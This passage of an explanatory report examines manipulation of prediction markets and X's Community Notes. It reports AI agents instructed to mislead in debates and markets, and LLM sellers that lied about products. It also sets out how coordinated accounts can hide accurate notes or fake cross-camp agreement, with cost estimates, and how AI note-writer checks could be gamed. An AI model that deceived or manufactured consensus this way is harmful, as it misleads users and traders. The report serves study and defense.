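| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half the agents were honest, and worse when most were not. The difference is clear only in the last row, because the uncertainty ranges overlap in the others. Begin and colleagues attribute debate's collapse to misleading arguments that spread faster than anyone can correct them. The market may have held up better because agents carried their winnings and losses from one question to the next, so those that bet on false answers had less money to bet later.

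When accounts are easy to create, a manipulator can create a majority of them, as the previous section described, but still needs money to dominate a market. This favors trading over discussion. However, the experiment compared a market with a debate and did not test a market in which the agents could also debate, as traders can in a prediction market with a comment section.

Begin and colleagues also gave the misleading agents a rule to skip any trade in which the price already strongly favored the true answer. The misleading agents skipped about 45 percent of their trades, and accuracy in markets with two honest agents and eight misleading ones rose from 55.2 to 77.2 percent. This shows how expensive it is to overturn a price that strongly favors one answer, but a manipulator willing to lose money would have no reason to follow such a rule.

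### How AI traders differ from people

In Corgnet and colleagues' model of chat, traders tell the truth partly because they dislike lying. Nobody has established that AI agents have a similar aversion. The sellers in Lei and colleagues' marketplace showed some restraint. They lied about roughly one in eight products, whereas the researchers calculated that a purely selfish seller would have lied about all of them. But in another set of runs with the same kind of market, they lied about roughly one in four. Galanis's agents became less honest after reading a summary of earlier results. A manipulator also chooses the model and writes its instructions, so even if most models were reluctant to lie, other traders would have little protection.

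Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured how often their ten agents were wrong on the same questions and found an average correlation of 0.70, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. If N agents have an error correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this number of independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

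Ten copies of the same model with a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies can't raise that above 1/0.70, which also rounds to 1.4. Neither ten nor forty agents trading together were more accurate than one alone. Ten agents from different model families, which had a correlation of 0.40, are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Much of the similarity seems to come from preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers people or other judges prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The test questions were chosen because they invite common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the effect. The researchers also tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

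Discussion is less likely to expose a false claim when the participants share the same errors. Ten comments from copies of one model add little more evidence than one comment, even if ten honest strangers own the accounts. The result resembles synthetic consensus, but it can arise without anyone intending it.

AI traders are also easy to steer with text. The chief executive's warning in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment raised the trade price by almost $6, and Galanis's summary changed what agents disclosed. The researchers put both texts in the agents' instructions, whereas a manipulator on a real platform would have to use comments or news that the agents read. The debate experiment is closer to that situation, but its scores don't show whether the honest agents changed their minds or were outnumbered.

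AI traders' similar errors and sensitivity to text may be worse in combination. Someone who wants to mislead human traders has to post a story to see who believes it, and risks exposure each time. Someone who knows or guesses which model many traders use can try hundreds of versions on a private copy, at little cost, and post only the one that works. No experiment here has measured how much this helps a manipulator, but the correlation of 0.70 suggests that a story that fools the private copy would often fool the traders too.

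## How does Community Notes decide what to publish, and does it work?

In the debate among AI agents, misleading arguments won once most of the participants were spreading them. Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, uses a scoring rule meant to stop one side from winning just because it has more people. Published notes are mostly reliable, but most false posts never get one.

### From proposal to display

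A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note of up to 280 characters, often with links to sources. The note's status is "Needs More Ratings" until enough other contributors with varied views have rated it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". It then becomes either "Currently Rated Helpful" or "Currently Rated Not Helpful", according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). X shows ordinary users only the notes rated helpful.

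*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the later steps. X recalculates the scores every hour, using ratings from about 1.5 million people on about 3 million notes. It waits a short time before displaying a successful note. New ratings can still remove the note until two weeks after its creation, when X fixes its status permanently. X also publishes its code and, after two days, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

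### How the score works

The scoring method is a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and on X's own Community Notes team, set out the model at its core. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating like this:

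Predicted rating = global average + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global average is the typical rating across all notes. The rater term is positive for generous raters and negative for harsh ones. The rater's and note's viewpoints are positions on a single line, and their product is large when both are far from the center on the same side. The note term is the approval that the other parts can't explain. X publishes a note when its note term reaches about 0.40.

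Without any information about people's politics, the model fits all these numbers together so that its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways therefore end up on opposite sides of the line.

Suppose the global average is 0.17, all the rater terms are zero, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates a note 1, and everyone in the second rates it 0. If the model fits these ratings exactly, then:

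1 = 0.17 + note term + note viewpoint

0 = 0.17 + note term − note viewpoint

Adding the two lines cancels the viewpoint term and gives a note term of 0.33, so the note stays hidden. If the second camp's average had been 0.8, the note term would be 0.73 and X would publish the note.

| First camp's rating | Second camp's rating | Note viewpoint | Note term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Hidden |
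| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | Shown |

The size of the camps doesn't affect the note term here. If 100 people in the first camp rate the first note 1 and ten people in the second rate it 0, its simple average is 0.91. But the two equations are the same as before, so the note term is still 0.33.

If only the first camp has rated the note, there is one equation, and the model could attribute the extra 0.83 to the note term, the note's viewpoint or any mixture of the two. The model settles this by penalizing every number that differs from zero, with a penalty five times higher for the note term than for the viewpoint. The split with the smallest total penalty gives one-sixth of the 0.83, or about 0.14, to the note term and the rest to the viewpoint. The model therefore treats one-sided support mostly as a sign of which side the note is on, unless ratings from the other side show otherwise.

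The penalties also mean that a good note needs a certain number of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that they have the same effect as giving every note about nine ratings of zero at the start. If a note's term would settle at s after unlimited ratings, then after k ratings it is about:

s × k / (k + 9)

The note that scored 0.73 therefore needs 11 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note that would settle at 0.45 needs 72. Even a note that everyone rates helpful, which would settle at 0.83, needs nine.

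X also applies other tests. For example, a note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and since late 2025 a second scoring model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. None of these tests checks whether a note is true, so an accurate correction that one camp rejects gets the same score of 0.33 as partisan spin.

### What happens to a post after a note appears

Notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear under. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. They compared each noted post with a "synthetic control", a mixture of posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. They weighted the mixture so that it gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace as the noted post until the note appeared. Any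 later gap is the estimated effect of the note.

In the 48 hours after a note was attached, posts gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts than their controls, 44.1 percent fewer likes, 21.9 percent fewer replies and 13.5 percent fewer views. But most of the spread happened before the note appeared, so over their whole life, noted posts had only 11.6 percent fewer reposts and 5.5 percent fewer views.

Speed mattered a great deal. Slaughter and colleagues divided the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear.

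| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The slowest notes had no detectable effect on reposts. Posts with these notes gained more views and replies than their controls, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped reading.

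Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each noted post with a similar one without a displayed note and compared how their repost counts changed. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2 percent on average, and the effect grew from 36 percent in the first hour to 67 percent in the twelfth. The effect was weaker for political posts and for accounts with many followers. Over a post's first 36 hours, notes reduced total reposts by an average of 14.9 percent, and by 10.1 percent for the median post.

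Part of the difference between 46 and 61 percent probably comes from the dates studied, since Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective over time. An earlier analysis by the same group put the fall between 46 and 55 percent for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied. Neither team could assign notes at random, so posts with notes may still differ from posts without them in ways the researchers didn't measure. But the two teams' different methods gave broadly similar results, and both passed checks in which the researchers looked for an effect where there should have been none.

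Notes also lead people to take posts down. In an earlier draft of the same study, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues' *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), users had deleted 17.3 percent of posts with a displayed note and 9.8 percent of those without. A separate study, described by the University of Rochester, found that users were 32 percent more likely to delete a post when the note was public than when only contributors could see it. Public embarrassment may explain this, but it may not affect someone who posts from a disposable account.

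These effects apply to posts that received a note. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied whether launching the program, first in the United States and then worldwide, reduced engagement with misleading posts as a group. They found no evidence that it had, and suggested that notes arrived too late to matter.

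### Do people trust the notes?

A correction also has to persuade readers. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on their group, participants saw the misleading posts with an unexplained warning from expert fact-checkers, an unexplained warning from community fact-checkers, a real Community Note, or nothing added.

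On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average trust was 59 for the expert warning, 57 for the community warning and 63 for the note. The note's advantage over the expert warning was 4.8 points after adjusting for differences between people and posts. People trusted the note more because it explained what was wrong, not because it came from the crowd, since the community warning scored slightly below the expert one. Notes also helped people most in recognizing misleading posts, raising their ratings of how misleading these were by 9.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the expert warning.

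Biden supporters trusted the notes more than Trump supporters did, by 68 to 58. The gain from showing a note instead of an expert warning was smallest, about 2 points, among Trump supporters when the misleading post favored their own side. But both groups trusted notes more than bare warnings. All the notes in the experiment had passed X's test of agreement, so the result may not hold for a system that published more contentious notes.

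This trust seems largely justified. In an earlier study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) checked 50 of the notes with the most helpful ratings. More than three-quarters were easy to understand and addressed the post's claim, and 64 percent cited a broad range of reliable sources. But the researchers found dozens of references to Russian propaganda outlets among published notes in general.

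Community Notes may also amplify the work of professional fact-checkers. Selvam and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Borenstein and colleagues as evidence of this. If platforms stop paying professionals because volunteers can replace them, notes may have fewer fact-checks to amplify.

### How many false posts get a note?

Most proposed notes never appear. Selvam and colleagues report that of the 1.85 million notes contributors had written by January 2025, 7.9 percent had helpful status, 4.0 percent had been rejected, and 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. Laprevotte gives a more recent publication rate of 9 percent.

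Many of these notes deserve to stay hidden, so a better test is whether notes appear on posts that someone else has found to be false. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of false claims about the US midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) adds that only 13 of the posts had notes, and that at least four of the false claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk. NewsGuard wrote of "claims", but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes the figure as a share of sampled posts. If those 13 posts are the remaining 6.9 percent, the sample contained about 188 posts.

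Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74 percent, according to Fortune (2024). The two organizations chose their posts differently, so the counts don't show that coverage has become worse. Both counts depend on which posts the researchers picked, and neither covers all the false posts on X.

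Many false or harmful posts also go without a note during emergencies. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts that made false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total, but only 10 percent carried a note. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump that July, just over 20 percent of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman carried one.

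A shortage of note writers explains only part of this. Half of the hurricane posts without a visible note had at least one proposed note that had not received enough helpful ratings. The researchers also reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 election with the most ratings. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had published only two of those.

In June 2026, during the Los Angeles mayoral race, a rumor spread on X that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that users wrote about fifty notes to correct this plainly false claim, but none appeared because the raters could not agree. These notes were in the same position as the one that scored 0.33 in the example above. A rumor like this could move a prediction market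 on the same race.

Agreement comes more easily on less divisive subjects. About half of the published notes that de la Fuente and colleagues classified were about lighter topics, such as entertainment and lifestyle. Most published notes on conspiracy theories dealt with fringe beliefs such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing, while claims of stolen elections were less likely to get a note. The researchers suspect that the program keeps its broad trust partly because it publishes few notes on the most bitter arguments, and that this trust might fall if it published more.

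There may also be too few raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) argues that AI programs that draft notes have moved the main bottleneck from writing notes to rating them, because people still have to judge every draft.

### How long does a note take?

In Chuai and colleagues' data to June 2024, the median time between a post and its note was 18.1 hours. The average was 62.9 hours, because some notes took many days. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median of 15.6 hours in the year to March 2025, and Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours. For the false hurricane posts that did get a note, the median was 46 hours.

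Posts spread much faster than that. Half of the reposts a noted post received in its first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours. Chuai and colleagues estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3 percent instead of 14.9 percent. After 24 hours, the estimated reduction was no longer statistically significant.

Reusing notes can save time. X already does this for images and videos, so a note about a picture can appear under other posts that contain it. Arora and colleagues tested the idea on written claims by searching Bluesky, a rival network, for 340 claims that had received notes on X. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 matching posts. A helpful note already existed when 47.8 percent of these posts went up, so those posts could have carried a correction from the start.

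The automatic matching system is not ready to reuse notes unsupervised. About 27 percent of the matches it proposed were wrong, and it missed about 30 percent of the real ones. Reuse also can't help with a new story, since somebody has to write the first note and others have to rate it.

### Meta's version

Meta ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's open-source algorithm as a starting point. In September 2026 it began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company funds to review its moderation decisions, says notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

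Mantzarlis (2026), in the Indicator article *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had found to be false since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5 percent of those on X. Meta replied that its notes label twice as many posts a day as its old fact-checking program did, and that its system is newer than X's. Meta could label more posts overall and still miss most of the ones AFP checked, since volunteers may choose different posts from professional fact-checkers. But the posts AFP selects probably include many of the false claims that do the most harm.

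For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the November midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag, but many others gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

Meta's system is also harder to study. Meta displays about 240 notes a day on average, but its public page links to only about 40 of the previous day's notes. It doesn't release the ratings, so outsiders can't work out why a note appeared or whether the people who rated it were acting together.

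### Publishing notes by precedent

Laprevotte's main proposal, from November 2026, is for notes that people like but too few have rated. Among notes that met all of the core model's conditions except the 0.40 threshold, a third had ratings good enough to pass eventually if similar ratings kept arriving. But 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

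The proposed rule drops the fixed threshold and compares each note with X's earlier decisions. For each side of the viewpoint line, it measures how strongly raters supported the note, how strongly they opposed it, how many rated it, and how many of those had strong views. This gives eight measures. X would publish a note if it met these conditions:

- It does at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X published in the past.
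- No note that X rejected did at least as well as it on all eight.
- Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass if one more person opposed it as strongly as the measures allow.

Laprevotte applied the rule to 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using the ratings they had received. The rule would have published 75.4 percent of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. If X displayed every note selected by either method, the share of notes displayed would rise from about 10.7 to 14.9 percent.

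Laprevotte judged the quality of the added notes using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These raters called the added notes helpful 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 86.5 percent for notes that only X's method had chosen and 90.8 percent for all notes X published. About a third of the notes that the rule published early would no longer have met it by the time their status became final.

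For notes that both methods published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, which would hardly change an 18-hour delay. The new rule would also make it harder for coordinated accounts to keep a good note hidden, but easier for them to get a bad one published.

### What a manipulator has to fear from a note

After a displayed note cuts reposts by 15 percent, someone spreading a false story on X would need about 18 percent more posts to get the same number of reposts. But if only 7 percent of false posts receive a note, the average cut is closer to 1 percent. This estimate is rough, because the posts that attract notes may be the ones that spread most widely. Still, software can write a few extra posts to make up the difference at almost no cost.

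The delay is worse for traders than for ordinary readers. Jonathan Lebed, the teenager who promoted tiny companies on message boards, posted shortly before midnight and sold his shares the next day. A note published after the median delay of 18 hours would have appeared at about six that evening, after the stock market had closed. Prediction markets can move within minutes, as one did after the fake Los Angeles poll, so a typical note would come too late for almost everyone who traded on such a story.

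Manipulators can also choose what to lie about. A false claim that one political party's supporters want to believe is less likely to get a note than a nonpartisan falsehood, such as a fake picture of a shark, and election contracts give manipulators a reason to spread partisan claims. The lack of a note may even make a false claim more believable, if readers assume that posts without notes have passed a check. Slaughter and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it.

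A late note still hurts a campaign that needs a false price to last for weeks, because it reduces later reposts and gives journalists and traders a sourced reason to doubt the story. If X reused notes across posts that make the same written claim, as it does across posts with the same picture, repeating a lie would also become less useful, and the campaign would have to keep inventing new lies.

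## What does it cost to fake agreement on Community Notes?

X's scoring rule stops one political camp from publishing a note through sheer numbers. But a manipulator can still get an accurate note hidden by disrupting the agreement honest raters have reached, or get a misleading note published by running accounts that seem to belong to both camps and having them all rate it helpful. Hiding a note takes fewer accounts, and the groups caught so far were trying to do that.

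### Hiding an accurate note

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated notes and raters because nobody can observe how helpful a real note truly is or what a real rater intends. Each of the 20,000 notes had a true level of helpfulness and a political leaning, and each of the 10,750 raters had a leaning and a degree of generosity. The raters gave about 1.84 million ratings, with some notes receiving far more than others, as on X. The researchers then ran X's published code on these ratings and checked its decisions against the notes' true helpfulness.

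In the coordinated version, the "bad" raters rated honestly most of the time but marked down any note that deserved to appear if it leaned toward the side they were targeting. When about 5 percent of all raters did this, the code began to hide more of the targeted notes than of the others. At about 20 percent, it hid every targeted note that deserved to appear, while notes on the other side still appeared as before. In the least favorable mix of polarization and selective rating among the honest raters, 5 percent was enough to hide nine in ten targeted notes.

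A filter in X's code ignores anyone whose ratings match Community Notes' eventual decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were rare. But the decisions come from the ratings, so a large enough group of bad raters changes the decisions its own ratings are checked against. In a version where bad raters marked down good notes from both sides, the filter failed once they made up about 12 percent of raters.

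Twenty percent of X's raters would be about 230,000 accounts, based on the 1.15 million raters in the data on which Truong and colleagues modeled their simulation. But the simulated bad raters came across notes at random, whereas a real group can target the notes it wants to hide. The simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, so 20 percent amounts to about 18 hostile ratings per note.

Laprevotte simulated that kind of targeted attack by adding ratings from a small group of established accounts to 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones.

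| Coordinated accounts | Published notes hidden | Pending notes published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

These figures come from a reconstruction of X's core model that leaves out several of its filters, so real attacks probably succeed less often. But the gap between the two columns is large, and a likely reason is that many published notes score just above the 0.40 threshold. In a similar reconstruction, their median score was 0.416.

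Suppose a note has that score and 57 ratings, the median number for published notes, and viewpoints cancel out. By the formula from the previous section, two more "not helpful" ratings from typical raters would take it below 0.40. X removes some published notes only when they fall below 0.39, which would take three. A note with 57 ratings that is stuck at 0.24 would need about 41 more "helpful" ratings from typical raters to appear.

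### Attempts on record

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the program. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to protect 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. They marked down 97 percent of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also posted their own notes, sometimes with identical wording, saying no correction was needed. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

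The notes on these tweets lost their helpful status more often than usual, which fits the simulated result for five accounts. It is unclear who ran the operation. It did not always succeed, and some of its objections were correct.

Other campaigns openly recruit real people. In March 2025, a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, which has more than 160,000 subscribers, asked them to give a poor rating to a note on one of its X posts, which made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. According to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), the note had earned its helpful rating in about three hours and lost it about a day later. CJR found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another.

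De la Fuente and colleagues found that an influencer with more than 100,000 followers had asked people to rate as unhelpful a note on posts that called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured" event. Many unhelpful ratings arrived within an hour, and the note disappeared. The commentator Jackson Hinkle made 24 such appeals in 2024, and half of those posts no longer have a visible note, though the cause is uncertain in each case. The researchers also looked for foreign influence operations and found no strong evidence that any had manipulated notes effectively.

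There are allegations on the other side of US politics too. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, alleged that volunteers for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign aimed to swarm X and block unwelcome notes. The article relies on a message from one user of the campaign's Discord server, and that message doesn't show that any note disappeared as a result.

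A search for fake accounts won't find followers who answer an influencer's appeal, because they are real people. But their ratings are hardly more independent than those of five accounts with one owner, since a single request prompted them all. These campaigns were easy to notice because the organizers either asked in public or reused the same text. A group that coordinated in private and varied its wording might have gone unnoticed.

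### Faking support from both sides

Publishing a misleading note is harder, because the note needs support from people who usually disagree. But X's model infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so someone who runs several accounts can build a rating history for each that places it in one camp or the other. When all the accounts then endorse the same note, the model counts this as agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus, a term other researchers also use for AI personas that pretend to agree on a forum.

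The researchers tested the idea on a copy of X's system rather than the live one. After 100 simulated accounts had each rated 100 existing notes, the accounts were spread across much of the viewpoint line. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to cross the display threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Note's score before the attack | With the viewpoints the simulated accounts reached | With the full range of viewpoints among real raters |
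|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (low enough for X to reject) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure is 10.7 percent, but 7.0 percent is closer to what its simulated accounts could have done. An attack of this size could not push through notes that honest raters clearly dislike. The easiest notes to push through were just short of the threshold, and some of those are accurate notes that one camp rejects.

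### The bill for one note

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note like this:

Cost = model training + (ratings × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings × cost of casting a rating)

An attacker first has to train a model to forecast how the system will score a note, because X releases its ratings data two days late. A small model trained on X's public data can do this. Processing the text of every note costs at most $20, and one provider's free allowance covers all of it, so the researchers count the training cost as zero.

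An account needs a verified phone number from a trusted carrier, and a cheap prepaid plan costs about $3 a month. Casting a rating takes about ten seconds, which is worth about 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Any account can currently rate any note, so each rating needs only one account. For ten ratings:

$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

Phone numbers make up $30 of this. The researchers consider 5 to 15 ratings typical, which would cost between about $15 and $46.

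The estimate doesn't include building each account's rating history. If each of the ten accounts first rates 100 notes, as in the simulation, the extra 1,000 ratings would add $50 at 5 cents each. Software could submit them for almost nothing, although no Community Notes product offers a public interface for submitting ratings automatically. AI agents would therefore save an attacker the cost of labor but not the cost of phone service.

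The estimate also leaves out the waiting time. X requires accounts to be at least six months old, and a company representative told Canadian members of parliament that X admits new contributors every week in a "fair and randomized process", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Ten phone plans would cost $180 over those six months instead of $30. The delay may matter more than the money, because someone who sees a chance to profit from a rumor today can't open ten accounts and use them tonight. They would need to have prepared the accounts in advance or get them from someone else.

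### Counting a random sample

X can't do much about the price of a phone plan, but it can make it harder for attackers to choose which notes their accounts influence. Suppose that X counted ratings on each note only from a random 1 percent of eligible raters. An attacker's account would then have a one-in-a-hundred chance of counting on the chosen note, so having ten that count would take about 1,000 accounts:

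$0 + (10 × 100 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $3,000.50

This is about a hundred times the original cost. The true figure would be somewhat higher because X picks accounts at random. With exactly 1,000 accounts, it would pick fewer than ten of them almost half the time.

However, an attacker can reuse the same accounts. With 1,000 accounts, about ten would count on each new note, so attacking 100 notes in a month would cost about $3,050, or $30.50 each. Without sampling, ten accounts could do the same for $80, or 80 cents each. Sampling therefore raises the cost of starting more than the cost of continuing. It would deter a lone prankster, but $3,000 is a small sum for a political campaign or a trader with a large position.

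The filter X introduced is less strict than this example. Contributors can still rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. It calculates a second score from the ratings it asked for and doesn't publish a note if the two scores differ too much. Honest raters lose nothing, and most notes don't have to wait longer.

The filter has little to compare when few people have given solicited ratings. Laprevotte examined one group of 11,498 unpublished notes and found that only 5.5 percent had at least three ratings from randomly chosen raters. Also, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can keep a note from appearing but can't restore one that hostile raters have pushed down. It therefore offers no protection against the kind of attack the five pro-Conservative accounts carried out.

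### What else the estimate misses

Several of X's other safeguards make a real attack more expensive than the formula implies. X looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes in similar ways, and it can drop their ratings or recalculate scores without them. This limits how often an attacker can reuse a group of accounts, and that reuse is what makes large attacks cheap. X also recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and a note that does too badly on this test must gather more ratings. A third safeguard requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line, but accounts built to look diverse meet that condition automatically.

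The estimate also leaves out ratings from other contributors. Once a note appears under a popular post, they see it and rate it, and a bad note may soon stop being shown. The attacker would then have to keep adding ratings, unless traders only need to believe the note for an hour.

The formula overstates the cost in other ways. The researchers chose the best ratings one at a time, so a smaller combination might sometimes be enough. Their forecasts used only the text of each note, not the post it described, and a better forecast would make each account more effective. Phone numbers may also be cheaper in bulk. The formula leaves out damage to reputation because contributors appear under automatically generated aliases and an attacker can throw an account away. Removing the aliases would expose honest fact-checkers to retaliation and discourage them from contributing.

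### Open code and data

X's openness helped Selvam and colleagues find this weakness, but it would also help an attacker exploit it. They concluded that X can't make the forecasting step much more expensive without giving up its commitment to open data. The two-day delay is a partial compromise because it prevents an attacker from watching scores change in real time. X also introduced the sampling filter before the paper came out.

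Secrecy would do little against the simplest attacks, because asking 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note doesn't require a model of the algorithm. But hiding the ratings would make such campaigns much harder for outsiders to find, since calculating a figure like Indicator's 97 percent requires knowing how particular accounts rated particular notes.

Meta's Oversight Board reported in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) that Meta had detected no coordinated manipulation of its notes. Outsiders can't check this because Meta has not yet published the ratings, though it said it planned to release data comparable to X's. The board was not convinced that Meta's safeguards match the threat, and warned that AI agents make it easier to open and manage accounts in large numbers. It advised Meta to leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of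 the initial expansion. Notes on Meta's platforms also stay open to new ratings for two weeks after they appear, which gives hostile raters time to organize.

X's own openness is not entirely dependable. Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* mentions that X's data feed "occasionally pauses without explanation".

### What each defense costs honest raters

Selvam and colleagues compare several ways to make an attack more expensive, most of which also burden legitimate users.

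| Defense | What it makes more expensive | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter identity checks | Each account | Shuts out some legitimate contributors |
| Tests that block automated rating | Each rating | Adds a chore and slows rating |
| A higher threshold, or more ratings per note | The number of ratings | Fewer good notes, and later ones |
| More than one viewpoint scale | The number of ratings | The model may reward agreement across differences in tone or humor instead of politics |
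| Less public code and data | Forecasting scores | Outsiders can't check the system |
| Comparison with a random sample | The number of accounts | Little, since anyone can still rate any note |

Laprevotte's results show a trade-off between safety and speed. With the proposed rule running alongside X's, one established account could hide 5.6 percent of published notes instead of 24.4 percent, but five accounts could get 17.7 percent of pending notes published instead of 4.0 percent. A stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing one supporting rating, lowers that 17.7 percent to 11.9 percent, but it also cuts the number of additional notes by about 45 percent and reduces the median time saved to about ten minutes. If a note must still qualify after losing two ratings, the figure falls to 7.0 percent, but the rule is then slower than X's current system for the typical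 note that both publish.

Truong and colleagues suggest cheaper defenses against attacks that hide notes. X could encourage people to rate notes from all sides, and watch more closely the raters who undervalue notes that are later published. It could also watch for a sudden fall in published notes from one side. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20 percent to about 1 percent, which would be easy to notice. But X would have to know which side each note is on. Its model's estimates of that became less accurate under attack, so the researchers recommend an independent way of classifying notes.

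## What changes when AI writes the notes?

Someone who wants to fake agreement on Community Notes has to control ratings, because a note stays hidden until enough contributors approve it. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. A year later, six AI accounts, all run by X, wrote 55 percent of the notes it published.

The idea of AI-written notes came partly from people who work on Community Notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed an open system in which people and language models write notes, and human raters with varied views decide which appear. X announced its AI Note Writer interface the next day.

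### How a program becomes a note writer

An operator needs an X account that doesn't already belong to a contributor, with a verified email address and phone number. The program's first notes don't go to raters. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by engineers on X's Community Notes team, explain how software checks the program's 50 most recent notes:

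- At least 95 percent must have working links.
- At least 98 percent must pass an automatic check for harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past notes and ratings scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 percent must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the bottom twentieth.

These checks don't test whether a note is true. Operators can also have drafts scored before submitting them, so a manipulator could rewrite misleading notes until they pass. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 submitted notes for rating. Of the other 33, only five failed the scoring test, and the rest either stopped before writing 50 notes or were admitted but never submitted any for rating.

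A new program can submit ten notes a day until it has written 20. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

Hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

X calculates this over the past 14 days, excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, or over the program's last 100 notes, whichever is higher.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
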